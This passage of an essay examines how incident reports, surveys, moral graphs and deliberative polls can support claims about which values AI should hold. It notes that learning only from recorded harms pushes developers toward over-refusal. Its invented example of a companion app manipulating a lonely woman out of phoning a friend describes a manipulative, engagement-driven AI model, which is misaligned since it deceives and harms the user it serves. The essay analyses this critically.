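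Incident reports record an event as a harm because a user, a journalist, an editor or a coder judged it harmful. Whoever classed a case of bromide poisoning as harmful was surely right, but the same judgement about an article critical of Mao is much easier to doubt. The coders then counted, grouped and named these judgements, which made them easier to use but did not correct any that were wrong.

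Correctly judging that something was a harm doesn't establish that anyone should have prevented it. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) accepts Ben Bradley's condition that a theory of harm shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong. Rabenberg is inclined to think that every political system, including egalitarian ones that redistribute wealth, harms some people, and that some of these harms are arguably justified. Similarly, a hiring program that stops favouring the boss's nephews leaves them worse off.

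Alexandrova discusses a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Nagel for keeping such judgements out of research. In Nagel's terms, researchers "appraise" when they endorse an ideal and judge whether something meets it, and "estimate" when they only measure how far something has the features that make up the ideal. He wanted scientists only to estimate. Researchers studying AI harms would then write, "If a harm is anything that a user finds distressing, these posts describe harms", without endorsing that definition of harm.

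Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose what follows the "if", and that similar choices come up throughout a study. She would rather let researchers make value judgements openly, while guarding against imposition and inattention. Imposition means building in values that the people being studied have good reason to reject. Inattention means making a value judgement without noticing it. "Improper Deconstruction of Cultural Figures" risks imposition. The coder who wrote "honesty" next to an invented law, without asking whether the chatbot was dishonest or merely mistaken, showed inattention.

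### Harmed compared with what?

Researchers who openly use the word "harm" still have to decide what it means. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is harmful overall for someone if they would have been better off without it. A temporal version compares the person's situation after the event with their situation before it. On non-comparative accounts, to suffer a harm is to be in a bad state.

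Suppose a man is going blind in a village without a doctor. He follows a chatbot's advice and ends up with badly blurred vision, but without the advice he would have lost his sight completely. On the counterfactual account, the advice didn't harm him, because he is better off than he would have been. On a simple non-comparative account, he has been harmed, because badly blurred vision is a bad state to be in. The verdicts are reversed for a billionaire whose trading program loses her a thousand dollars, because she is worse off than she would have been but isn't in a bad state.

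Rabenberg thinks the billionaire does suffer a slight harm, and that cases like the man's count against the non-comparative account. In one of his examples, a magician replaces someone's torn-off arm with a new one that hurts when raised. It would be odd to say the magician harmed the patient. Elizabeth Harman, who defends a non-comparative view, replies that in some cases like this the helper only kept the person out of a worse state and didn't cause the bad one. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two approaches and counts both a loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harms, which would cover the billionaire and the man.

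The comparative account also needs something to compare with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which applies it to AI, recommends measuring harm against a specific default action or policy. Put roughly, for a single outcome:

harm = max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

Suppose the man's eyesight, scored out of 10, is 4 after the chatbot's advice. It would have been 0 if the chatbot had said nothing and 9 if it had sent him to the hospital in the next town. The advice did no harm compared with saying nothing, but it did 5 points of harm compared with a referral. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines the harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision. An incident report can't establish which baseline to use, because choosing one means deciding what the chatbot should have done for him.

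Chatbots also raise a version of the problem philosophers call preemption. Suppose the man with bromide poisoning would otherwise have asked a rival chatbot and received the same advice. He is then no worse off for having asked this one, so on the counterfactual account its advice didn't harm him. Such cases may not be rare, since developers train their models on much of the same text. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* judges that the counterfactual account and its main rival are probably both false, and reports Bradley's view that the concept of harm should be abandoned. Researchers have to code incidents before philosophers settle the question, but a codebook could at least state which comparison coders should make.

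### A lonely user and her friend

Premise 4 has a further problem even when everyone agrees that an event was harmful. In this invented case, a woman who has just moved to a new city tells her companion app that she is lonely and might phone an old friend. The app replies that the friend hasn't rung her in months, that a call would only upset her, and that she and the app could have a cosy evening instead, and she doesn't phone.

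A coder could reasonably name several values the app lacked. It lacked honesty, because it had no basis for predicting how the friend would react, and respect for her autonomy, because it steered her decision. It also lacked care, since she needs friends, and perhaps loyalty, if its maker earns more the longer she keeps using it. A chatbot that held any one of these values would probably not have said what this one did, so the incident supports all four about equally.

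The values support different responses when the case changes. Suppose the friend has borrowed money from her three times without repaying it, and she always feels worse after they talk but still wants to phone.

| Value | What a chatbot that held it might do |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Remind her of what she has said about the friend before |
| Respect for autonomy | Help her plan the call |
| Care | Suggest that she phone somebody else |
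| Loyalty | Advise her as it would if its maker earned nothing from her staying |

A thousand more reports like the first wouldn't help choose between these. Researchers would need cases like the second, and would also need to know which response was right, which a complaint can't establish.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) faced this sort of choice with each of the 146 complaints about companion chatbots they collected for *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* The complaints came from six social media platforms, some in English and some in Chinese. The researchers assigned each post to one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. The largest groups were universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare) with 37 posts, conformity with 25, power with 23 and security with 21. The smallest was benevolence, with 3.

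The researchers included a post only if the user described the conflict as distressing or unacceptable, and they left out playful or consensual role-play. They say they don't judge whether the user's boundary was reasonable. They also warn that the counts describe their dataset and aren't estimates of how common such conflicts are.

Their examples show how much the value label depends on the coder. Two users complained that a chatbot had denied who they were. One chatbot suggested that a lesbian user try being bisexual, which the researchers coded under universalism. The other told a user that she wasn't a real woman, which they coded under tradition. In a third post, a chatbot said, "I'm doing this for your own good", and the user answered that the chatbot didn't understand what that meant. The researchers coded this under benevolence, but self-direction would have fitted as well.

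A label can also refer to either the user's value or the chatbot's. In the universalism example, the value is the user's, who said that everyone should be accepted. In the power example, it seems to be the chatbot's, which said that the lives of "lower-class people" had nothing to do with it. Under premise 4, the 23 posts about power would support the conclusion that AI should value power, which nobody wants. The researchers don't make this mistake, since they coded the value "implicated" in each conflict, not the one that would have prevented it. But someone who saw only the counts could easily make it.

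Xiao and colleagues do reach a normative conclusion, but they use a different argument. They built Minion, a browser extension that suggests replies to a chatbot during a conflict, and had 22 people use it for a week. Users tried persuasion, set boundaries and appealed to rules, as they might with a person. But the chatbot forgot or overrode the boundaries, had nothing at stake in the conflict, and could apologise on request without anyone being accountable. The researchers argue that it is therefore unfair to leave users to repair the worst conflicts, and that platforms must provide safeguards. This argument depends on a view about who should bear a burden, and it would be equally strong if the ten counts had been different.

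### Three hundred small harms and three large ones

Developers can't work on every value at once, so they may want to know which matter most. The obvious method is to start with the longest row in the table.

Suppose a database has 300 reports of a chatbot giving a rude answer and 3 of a chatbot talking someone into a dangerous overdose. Suppose also that each rude answer has a severity of 1 and each overdose has a severity of 1,000.

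- Rude answers: 300 × 1 = 300
- Overdoses: 3 × 1,000 = 3,000

Rudeness makes up 99% of the reports but only 9% of the total harm. Rudeness and overdoses would account for equal harm if an overdose had a severity of 100, so the ranking depends on a number that isn't in the reports. It also depends on whether severities can be added up. Some people think no number of rude answers could matter as much as one death, so they would reject multiplying the number of reports by their severity.

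Researchers can ask people how bad a harm would be instead of counting how often it is mentioned. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues had 295 Americans imagine uses of AI, describe what could go wrong and rate the impact on an eight-point scale. When participants thought about misuse or unintended consequences, 32.5% mentioned economic harms, with an average rating of 5.39. Only 16.9% mentioned physical harms, but these averaged 6.70. Harms that would hold back progress had the highest average, 7.50, but only 2% of participants, about six people, mentioned them, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The ratings are opinions about imagined events, but they show that the most common worry need not be the most serious one.

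### What a list of harms leaves out

If a chatbot refuses to tell a mother how much paracetamol she can give a feverish baby, she probably won't report an incident. She may not even know that a good answer would have spared the baby a bad night. Harms from not building a system are even harder to record, because there is no event to report and nobody to complain about.

Mun and colleagues asked participants to pick a use for AI and say what harm would follow if nobody ever developed it. About one in six said there would be none, and one participant said that "we won't know what we are missing out on". Others thought that immigrants would go without translation or that people would die of illnesses AI could have helped to treat. How severe participants judged this harm to be had the most significant effect on whether they thought the use should go ahead, more than the harms and benefits of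 developing it. So a database that contains only what AI did may omit the consideration that mattered most to these participants.

Whether a refusal is a harm depends on the account of harm. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes a problem that the counterfactual account has with omitted actions. If Batman doesn't give Robin a new set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, which is absurd. The mother's case seems different, perhaps because people expect a chatbot that offers medical information to give some. Whatever the right account is, a developer who learns only from recorded harms will lean towards refusing, since a chatbot that refuses everything never invents a law or recommends an overdose.

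A chatbot could cause none of the listed harms and still be dull and unhelpful, just as a teacher who never hits or insults a pupil may teach nothing. When Mun and colleagues asked about benefits, people mentioned personal growth, time saved and better communication. Humour, curiosity and encouragement aren't the opposite of any common incident.

A list also doesn't show what to do when two of its entries conflict. Suppose the lonely woman tells her companion app that she has taken too many pills and begs it not to tell anyone. If the app can contact her sister, it has to choose between her privacy and her life. Both "data leakage" and "life safety" are on the incident-based scale. Most people would choose her life because they think it matters more here, and they would think so whichever entry had more reports. If she had only said she was sad, many would choose privacy.

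### The same harm in a school

Premise 2 assumes that K is the same thing wherever it occurs. In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue that general lists of harms don't work until communities adapt them to their own settings. They call this vernacularization, a term from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights and make them their own.

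Their main example is misinformation in schools. A general list defines it as false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. They argue that in a school it also damages the trust between pupils and teachers and deprives pupils of a chance to develop, and that the teacher will probably get the blame. They rename the category "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms". Schools also have different privacy norms, since they tolerate more supervision by teachers but value a space where pupils can make mistakes without lasting consequences.

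The argument applies to values as well as harms. A tutoring program that lets a pupil work through a wrong answer for ten minutes before stepping in may be teaching well, but a program that does this to a nurse calculating a dose is dangerous. A coder who files both under "withheld the correct answer" makes K recur, but also combines good behavior with bad.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos want communities to do the adapting, but their worked example comes from two researchers and the literature on education, and they present it only as one plausible result. Local knowledge also doesn't close Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. If a school tolerates close surveillance of its pupils, that is another fact about what people accept, and the pupils might have good reason to object.

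### A smaller conclusion

Recorded harms can still support moral conclusions if the bridge premise is modest enough. Premise 3 required developers to prevent whatever people repeatedly report as a harm. A more defensible premise is that serious injury, when the victim didn't consent to the risk, counts against a design that contributed to it. The argument about the bromide case then runs:

1. A chatbot's advice contributed to a man's poisoning.
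2. He hadn't agreed to run that risk.
3. Serious unconsented injury counts against a design that contributed to it.
4. So the poisoning counts against the chatbot's design.

Somebody still has to check the first two premises, since an incident report is only an allegation. The third is a moral claim and needs a defence, but very few people would reject it. It uses the word "injury" instead of "harm", so it avoids most of the dispute over what harm is. It applies even if a rival chatbot would have given the man the same advice. It also doesn't depend on how many others were poisoned, so three overdoses can count for more than three hundred rude answers.

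A developer who knows about the poisoning has a reason to change the design, and needs a stronger reason to keep it. If two designs are otherwise equally good, the developer should choose the one that leads to fewer poisonings. Coding helps by grouping the bromide case with similar ones, perhaps about mushrooms or medicines, so the developer can see a pattern and write tests for it.

None of this establishes that AI should hold any particular value, such as honesty, because a filter on medical advice might prevent the injuries just as well. Researchers could test this by training one model to care about accuracy, giving another a filter, and comparing how often each gives dangerous advice in situations new to both. If the first model did clearly better, the injury reports, the experiment and the bridge premise would together give developers a reason to train for that value.

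This premise doesn't cover many entries on the lists, such as dull answers, copyright infringement, rude remarks about Mao, and role-play that the user agreed to. It probably doesn't cover the woman who never phoned her friend either, because she installed the app herself and no doctor could find an injury. Counting her evening against the app's design would require another premise about what people lose when a program replaces their friends, and many of the app's users would dispute it.

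## How coded findings can serve as premises in moral argument

A survey of companion app users could show how many accept a premise about what people lose when a program replaces their friends, but they could all be wrong. Anyone who defends the premise has to give reasons for it. Moral philosophers most often do this through reflective equilibrium, adjusting moral judgements and principles to each other until they fit.

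Reflective equilibrium starts from moral judgements because, as Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, morally neutral facts can't justify moral principles by themselves. This doesn't settle whose judgements to use or when to trust them.

### What counts as a considered judgement

The American philosopher John Rawls gave an early and strict answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted judges of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own prejudices and can imagine what each interest means to the people who have it. He didn't require them to hold any particular principles, because he planned to test principles against their judgements and such a requirement would have made the argument circular. Each judgement also had to pass seven tests. The table applies these tests to a typical answer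 from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey data, in which people described their ideal AI in about 40 words.

| Rawls's test | The survey answer |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for the verdict | Passes |
| The judge doesn't stand to gain from it | Doubtful, since respondents may use chatbots themselves |
| It settles an actual conflict of interests | Fails |
| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a say | Fails |
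| The judge feels certain | Unknown |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | Varies with the value |
| The judge didn't reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle | Probably passes |

Under Rawls's sixth test, no verdict counts as considered if a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third don't know. The respondents were divided over whether AI should seem human, so their judgements on that question would probably fail. Their judgements about truthfulness do better, but they didn't have to choose between truth and anything else, such as sparing a novelist's feelings.

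Rawls later relaxed these requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, his 1971 version requires the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. Philosophers who use the method now rely heavily on imaginary cases, which the 1951 version excluded. Some would allow any opinion at the start because they think the process can correct it later. Even hesitant judgements may be worth keeping. The encyclopedia's example is someone on the far right who feels a faint, hesitant sympathy for equality, and who might find good arguments for equality if they didn't have to discard that sympathy first.

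A quick survey answer can therefore be a starting point for the person who gave it. It's less clear how anyone else can use it, because in reflective equilibrium people work with judgements they hold themselves. A developer who learns that 131 respondents want a humanlike AI has learned a fact about them, but she needs to change her own views only if she comes to share their judgement or finds a reason to in what they wrote.

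### Warmth without pretence

Suppose this developer starts with the judgements that a chatbot shouldn't tell a lonely man that it missed him and shouldn't claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks. She explains both with the principle that a chatbot must never talk as if it were a person.

She then reads the answers coded under human likeness. One respondent said plainly that AI has no feelings but still wanted compassion from it. This answer contradicts her assumption that anyone who wanted warmth from AI also wanted it to pretend to have feelings.

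This makes her think of a new case. A woman whose mother has just died asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the bank, and the chatbot begins by saying it's sorry about her mother. The principle forbids this, since being sorry is something people do. The developer thinks it over and sees nothing wrong with the reply, as long as the woman knows she is talking to a chatbot. So the developer revises the principle: a chatbot must not lead users to believe it is human or cares about them. The new version still rules out telling the lonely man that it missed him, because he might believe it.

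The developer would have had the same reason to revise her principle whether one respondent or a thousand had made the point. The coding led her to the answer and corrected an assumption, but the revision also depended on her own judgement about the condolence. Someone who still finds a machine's condolences insulting after thinking it over can reject that judgement and keep the old principle.

So far the developer has only fitted a principle to a few cases, which is close to what philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, in which she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from ethics, psychology and elsewhere. Her revised principle depends on what leads people to believe that a program cares about them. If psychologists found that users who start out knowing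 it doesn't care still come to believe it does after months of nightly conversation, the principle would forbid much more warmth, at least in companion apps.

Daniels adds that a background theory should have some support besides the judgements it is meant to back up. Coding can provide this support, but not if the labels already express those judgements. Suppose a coder labelled conversations "manipulative warmth" because he disliked their tone. Using those labels as evidence that warm chatbots mislead people would only restate his disapproval. If he had recorded only whether users later said that the chatbot cared about them, the developer would have learned something new.

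A person can meet all these conditions and still be confident and badly wrong. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as only provisionally fixed. Reflective equilibrium gives a premise a defence that other people can examine, which a count of respondents does not, but it doesn't prove the premise.

### What bioethicists do with interviews

Bioethicists have spent decades trying to connect what patients, relatives and doctors tell interviewers with what hospitals ought to do. Critics of this work, known as empirical bioethics, say it rests on a mistake. De Vries and Gordijn (2009), in *Empirical Ethics and Its Alleged Meta-Ethical Fallacies*, distinguish three accusations: that researchers derive an "ought" from an "is", that they commit the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, treating "good" as another name for some natural property, such as being what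 people want), and that they ignore the distinction between facts and values. De Vries and Gordijn ask whether empirical ethics *necessarily* does these things, which is the right question because errors in careless studies don't discredit careful ones.

*Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* (2014) uses evidence from families and experts to support a claim about what death is and what condition patients in a permanent vegetative state are in. It then adds a separate moral premise about how that condition matters, for example that if a patient is dead, it can be permissible to retrieve the organs. This avoids the problem of inferring what hospitals should do from what relatives think is right. The argument has the right form, although relatives' accounts seem better evidence of how families understand death than of whether a patient has died.

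Researchers could argue about companion apps in the same way. Coded diaries might support the claim that people who use the apps every night see their friends less. The premise that losing touch with friends is bad for people would need a separate defence, which wouldn't have to come from the diaries.

*How Experience Confronts Ethics* (2009) objects to this division of labour because, if facts only help people apply the norms they already have, experience can never challenge those norms. Experience did challenge a norm in the condolence example, where the respondent's remark led the developer to a case that her principle got wrong, and she gave up the principle. She still needed a moral judgement to see that the principle was wrong.

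*Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* (Ives, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) reports 15 standards that at least 13 of 16 European researchers supported at a meeting in 2015. Under these standards, researchers should say how they think facts and norms are related, explain and justify how they combine the two, and describe the reasoning that leads to their conclusions. The participants couldn't agree on what combining the two means. Some thought that data support only the factual premises of a moral argument, while others thought that data have moral force of their own.

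The twelfth standard was the most disputed. It required an "explicit and robust ethical argument", meaning an attempt to convince somebody of a position by giving reasons. The group debated it for more than 90 minutes, and only 12 of the 16 participants voted for it. The organisers then replaced "ethical argument" with "normative analysis", which also covers suggesting improvements and clarifying a complicated issue, and the standard passed with 13 votes. Some participants still felt that analysis is not normative unless it tries to convince someone.

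The stricter wording seems better for lists of AI values. A developer given a list headed "values AI should hold" is being told what to do, so she is entitled to an argument for those values. A researcher who only wants to describe what people value can leave out that heading and the argument.

Carter (2018), in *Debating diversity*, admires much of this work but would treat the standards as a record of a conversation rather than enforce them on the field. There is still some need for them. *The use of empirical research in bioethics* (2017) surveyed researchers in twelve European countries and found that only 35% of the 175 who did empirical work had ever tried to combine their findings with a normative analysis. Of the 47 who described their methods, 13 named reflective equilibrium or something like it, and three named grounded theory, which has no step for justifying a moral claim.

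Researchers who say they use reflective equilibrium may not actually be using it. Many who described their work for *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative* (2023) characterised the method as little more than going back and forth between data and theory, and they rarely mentioned being willing to change their principles. Researchers also commonly say that data merely "inform" a recommendation. *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* (2022) warns that this word can seem to excuse them from explaining how the facts bear on the recommendation, which they still have to do. The warning applies equally to a coded list meant to "inform" the design of a chatbot.

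### Stakeholders' values in design

Engineers face the same problem when they decide what to build. Value sensitive design is a method for building technology that reflects the values of the people it affects. Designers identify these people and the values at stake, study what the people care about, and examine how technical choices support or hinder those values. They also consider indirect stakeholders, who may never use the technology themselves, such as the family of a patient with a medical device.

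Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), apply the method to an app for people with a chronic lung disease. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and recommends anything from breathing exercises to contacting a doctor immediately. Sending people to the doctor too readily adds to the pressure on the health service, but waiting too long may harm a patient. The researchers talked to two patients, a GP, a GP's assistant and a pharmacist, and turned their dilemmas into short scenarios. Three participants from the researchers' own institute then tried out a workshop for identifying values. With so few people involved, the researchers sensibly present the values that came up only as illustrations of the method.

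They also adopt the field's usual definition of a value as whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", which can include parental supervision of teenagers as well as fairness. If a delivery company considers it important to know where its couriers are at every minute, and the couriers consider it important not to be tracked that closely, both have values under this definition.

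In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design treats what stakeholders value as morally valuable, without a way to tell the two apart. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren proposed in 2018 that designers commit to an ethical theory. Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who wrote the standard book on the method, reply that the method is open to any ethical theory and that the people involved in a design can decide what makes a value moral. Ziegfeld and colleagues mention interviews that ask stakeholders why they find something acceptable, which at least give designers reasons to assess.

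Under Friedman and Hendry's reply, each design team chooses its own bridge premise. The courier company's team might choose a theory that puts efficiency first, and a team from the couriers' union might choose one based on rights. Both would be using the method correctly. If a team committed to a theory in advance, the premise would be explicit, as Jacobs and Huldtgren want, but anyone who rejects the theory could still reject the design.

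A study in Vienna, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tried using three theories at once. Its 71 participants were master's students in information systems, who analysed a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. After about six hours of teaching on the theories, they answered three questions:

- What consequences would widespread use have for everyone affected? (utilitarianism)
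- What would it do to people's characters? (virtue ethics)
- Which of your personal maxims, of the sort you'd want as a universal law, would it help or harm? (deontology, the ethics of duty)

Two coders sorted the students' 1,471 ideas and identified 113 values, including 47 virtues. The question about consequences produced the most value ideas, 583, compared with 386 for character and 295 for maxims. But 44 of the 47 virtues came up under the question about character. Some students worried, for instance, that a child who always has a talking bear for company might lose courage. That seems a real gain from asking about character, since few people would think of it if they were just asked to list a smart toy's risks.

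The researchers were disappointed that the students hardly mentioned the natural environment. They report a single environmental value, for the courier app, though their appendix lists environmental protection among the values that a quarter of participants named for both the app and the bear. Either way, the environment was missing from the analysis of the telemedicine platform. The researchers also compared the students' values with a published list of 11 principles and found that they covered most of the list and went well beyond it. They didn't compare them with those of students who had thought about values for as long without any theory, so it's hard to say how much the philosophy helped.

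The theories also served a different purpose here from the one the critics had in mind. They helped students find values, which somebody still had to justify. More than half of the students named privacy when they thought about their maxims, and the researchers suspect that many were repeating what they had read in the press. A student who writes "privacy" in answer to a question inspired by Kant hasn't given a Kantian argument for it.

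### Letting participants judge which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, hand part of that job to the participants. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked how a chatbot should respond to one of three awkward requests. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. The process worked like this:

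1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in responding, and sometimes about choices they had made themselves or people they admired.
2. It summarised the result on a "values card", with a title and a list of things to attend to.
3. It wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's.
4. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
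5. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that type of situation.

The result, which the researchers call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value.

A coded list can give two people the same code, "honest", even if they mean different things by it. The cards deal well with this weakness by splitting honesty into several, including one about matching claims to the evidence, one about preventing misunderstandings and one about saying what feels true even when it's hard. The two people can then find out whether they mean the same thing.

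The graph supplies the bridge premise that, in a given situation, AI should follow the value participants judge to be wiser. This is more plausible than a premise about frequency, because a value that few people start with can still rank highest. Among 60 participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the process can find expertise without anyone choosing experts beforehand. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

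A sceptic can reject the premise because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write stories in which the change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving of good storytelling. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the results. They could check by showing half the participants a story that moves from value A to value B, and the other half an equally good story that moves from B to A. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing rather than participants' views about which value is wiser.

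The researchers call one value "wiser" than another for a person if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other, perhaps because it makes clear what mattered about the other. The votes also don't quite match this definition, because participants were judging a fictional person's change, and most had presumably never lived by both values.

People with firm moral convictions have a further reason to object. When a participant says "Abortion is murder," the interviewer treats it as a slogan and asks what the participant pays attention to in their own choices. The resulting card might be about helping the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to. The researchers think that many conflicts between values disappear this way, and participants whose first answers sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that their values had expressed what they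 cared about. But "Abortion is murder" is a claim about what abortion is, and the card leaves that claim out, so the conflict may have disappeared because nobody discussed it.

The strongest results concern fairness. When participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% agreed that its position was fair. This could support a different premise, that an AI serving a whole population should follow values chosen by a process that the population accepts as fair. Someone could accept that premise while believing that the winning values are mistaken, as people accept the results of elections they lose. But it would cover only the people whose acceptance researchers had tested, who were all Americans. The researchers also note that the right values for a human therapist may be wrong for an AI in the same role.

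In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. They argue that preferences mix values up with addictions, fads and social pressure, so that a lonely person's endless scrolling looks like a wish to scroll. Written principles don't solve this, because a string of text can contain a value, a slogan or a rule. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values. If a user asked about health, an assistant might work out that she wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical.

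Edelman and colleagues' premise is roughly that AI and institutions should serve what people would endorse on reflection, even where it differs from what they click on. Most people accept this about gambling addicts, but it's harder to accept when a user insists that she has thought about it and likes scrolling. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists for relying on outside moral judgements to decide which preferences count, but somebody using their own model must also decide what counts as a value and what counts as a compulsion. Edelman and colleagues would make such decisions openly, but the user could still reject them.

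### Values that nearly everyone shares

A premise that hardly anyone rejects would avoid many of these disputes. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John P. Nelson looks for such premises in what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. These are a political community's near-consensus beliefs about people's rights, their obligations and the principles governments should follow. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported values including freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety. Over 80% supported privacy and access to health care.

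These figures also come from people's answers, but Nelson takes them more seriously than a list of wishes for chatbots because public values have come out of long political conflict and compromise, and people have written them into constitutions, laws and court decisions. Public values also change more slowly than opinions about a new technology, which can change as soon as people learn more about it. The bridge premise is that those who govern and build AI should advance the goals that almost everyone in their society already endorses.

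The remaining 10% or 20% could reject this premise, and so could people in other countries who use American chatbots. Nearly everyone in a society can also be wrong, as many societies once were about slavery. Nelson doesn't claim that public values are eternal or universal. The premise is probably easier to defend as a rule for democratic governments, which need broad support, than as a guide to what is right.

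It also isn't obvious what a public value implies for a chatbot's behaviour. Freedom of speech in American law mainly restrains the government. One supporter of free speech can think that a chatbot should refuse to write a racist speech, while another thinks that the refusal is censorship. Nelson concedes that people disagree about what these values mean in particular cases, and says that everyone supports fairness in the abstract. Values with broader support may give less guidance about what a chatbot should do.

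Nelson doesn't expect polls to resolve this, because they capture a single moment and don't help citizens understand the technology or each other. He wants them to have time to learn about AI, discuss it together and work out what their priorities are and why.

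## Deliberative polling compared with coding

Nelson's complaint that polls capture a single moment isn't new. In 1988 the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample, give them balanced information, hold a moderated discussion, and survey them again. Fishkin wants to measure what the public would think if it were informed and had heard the arguments on each side, because many people who answer an ordinary poll have hardly considered the question.

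People whose wishes are coded have usually had no chance to deliberate about them. The PRISM respondents, for example, wrote about 40 words each, and nobody asked them what they would give up to get a truthful chatbot. Since 2023, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run several deliberative polls about AI, often with AI companies.

### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, held a forum on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe these steps:

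1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 people and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third said yes.
2. The researchers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the surveys without joining any discussion.
3. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
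4. They met by video in small groups. Software ran the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk, stepped in when someone was rude and moved the group through the agenda.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Group discussions and panels alternated over a weekend.
6. Participants and the control group then answered the survey again. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

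The researchers need a control group because people also change their minds for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news. They calculate the effect of deliberation as a difference between two differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, provided the person knows and can delete the history. In Spain, participants' average rating rose from 7.32 to 8.15, while the control group's fell from 7.33 to 7.17. The two groups started with nearly the same average, so the effect of 0.99, the difference between their changes, is convincing.

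The American result for the same proposal is less convincing. The participants' average rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group's went from 7.49 to 7.50. The effect, 0.51, is statistically significant, but after a weekend of discussion the participants ended with the same average as people who had stayed at home. They had started lower, perhaps by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink on a second measurement.

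Across 36 proposals, the effect was significant for 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the usual 5% threshold. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that stays the same after people hear the counterarguments is also a considered judgement. That's reasonable, but it also means an ordinary survey would have given Meta most of the same American answers for much less money.

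### Human-like chatbots, with and without disclosure

Meta's forum provides better evidence than the coded PRISM answers on whether chatbots should seem human. PRISM respondents were divided on this, but they were not asked whether it mattered that users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta's participants answered that as a separate question.

| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
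|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 47.5% → 48.2% | 41.9% → 39.6% | 37.7% → 53.7% | 39.4% → 43.4% |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7% → 63.4% | 53.3% → 57.9% | 45.9% → 61.5% | 47.1% → 51.7% |
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2% → 23.6% | 17.1% → 14.8% | 18.0% → 18.8% | 23.4% → 18.7% |

After deliberation, a majority in every country accepted a very human-like chatbot if users knew it was a chatbot, and fewer than a quarter accepted one if users didn't know. So people who seem to disagree about human likeness may agree about disclosure. A coder could not have found this in answers that never mentioned disclosure.

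Part of the increase in support came from people who previously had no opinion. The share of Spanish participants who answered "don't know" to the general question fell from 6.6% to 0.9%, which could account for up to six of the sixteen points.

Participants were also only partly informed. After the forum, 37.3% of the Americans could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 29.5%. In Brazil the share fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%, although the answer was in the briefing materials. Participants learned more about hallucinations, gaining roughly 16 to 20 points everywhere except Brazil, where they gained about 7. The second survey therefore measures what people think after becoming somewhat better informed, which falls short of Fishkin's aim.

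### Glasses, agents and a Colorado law

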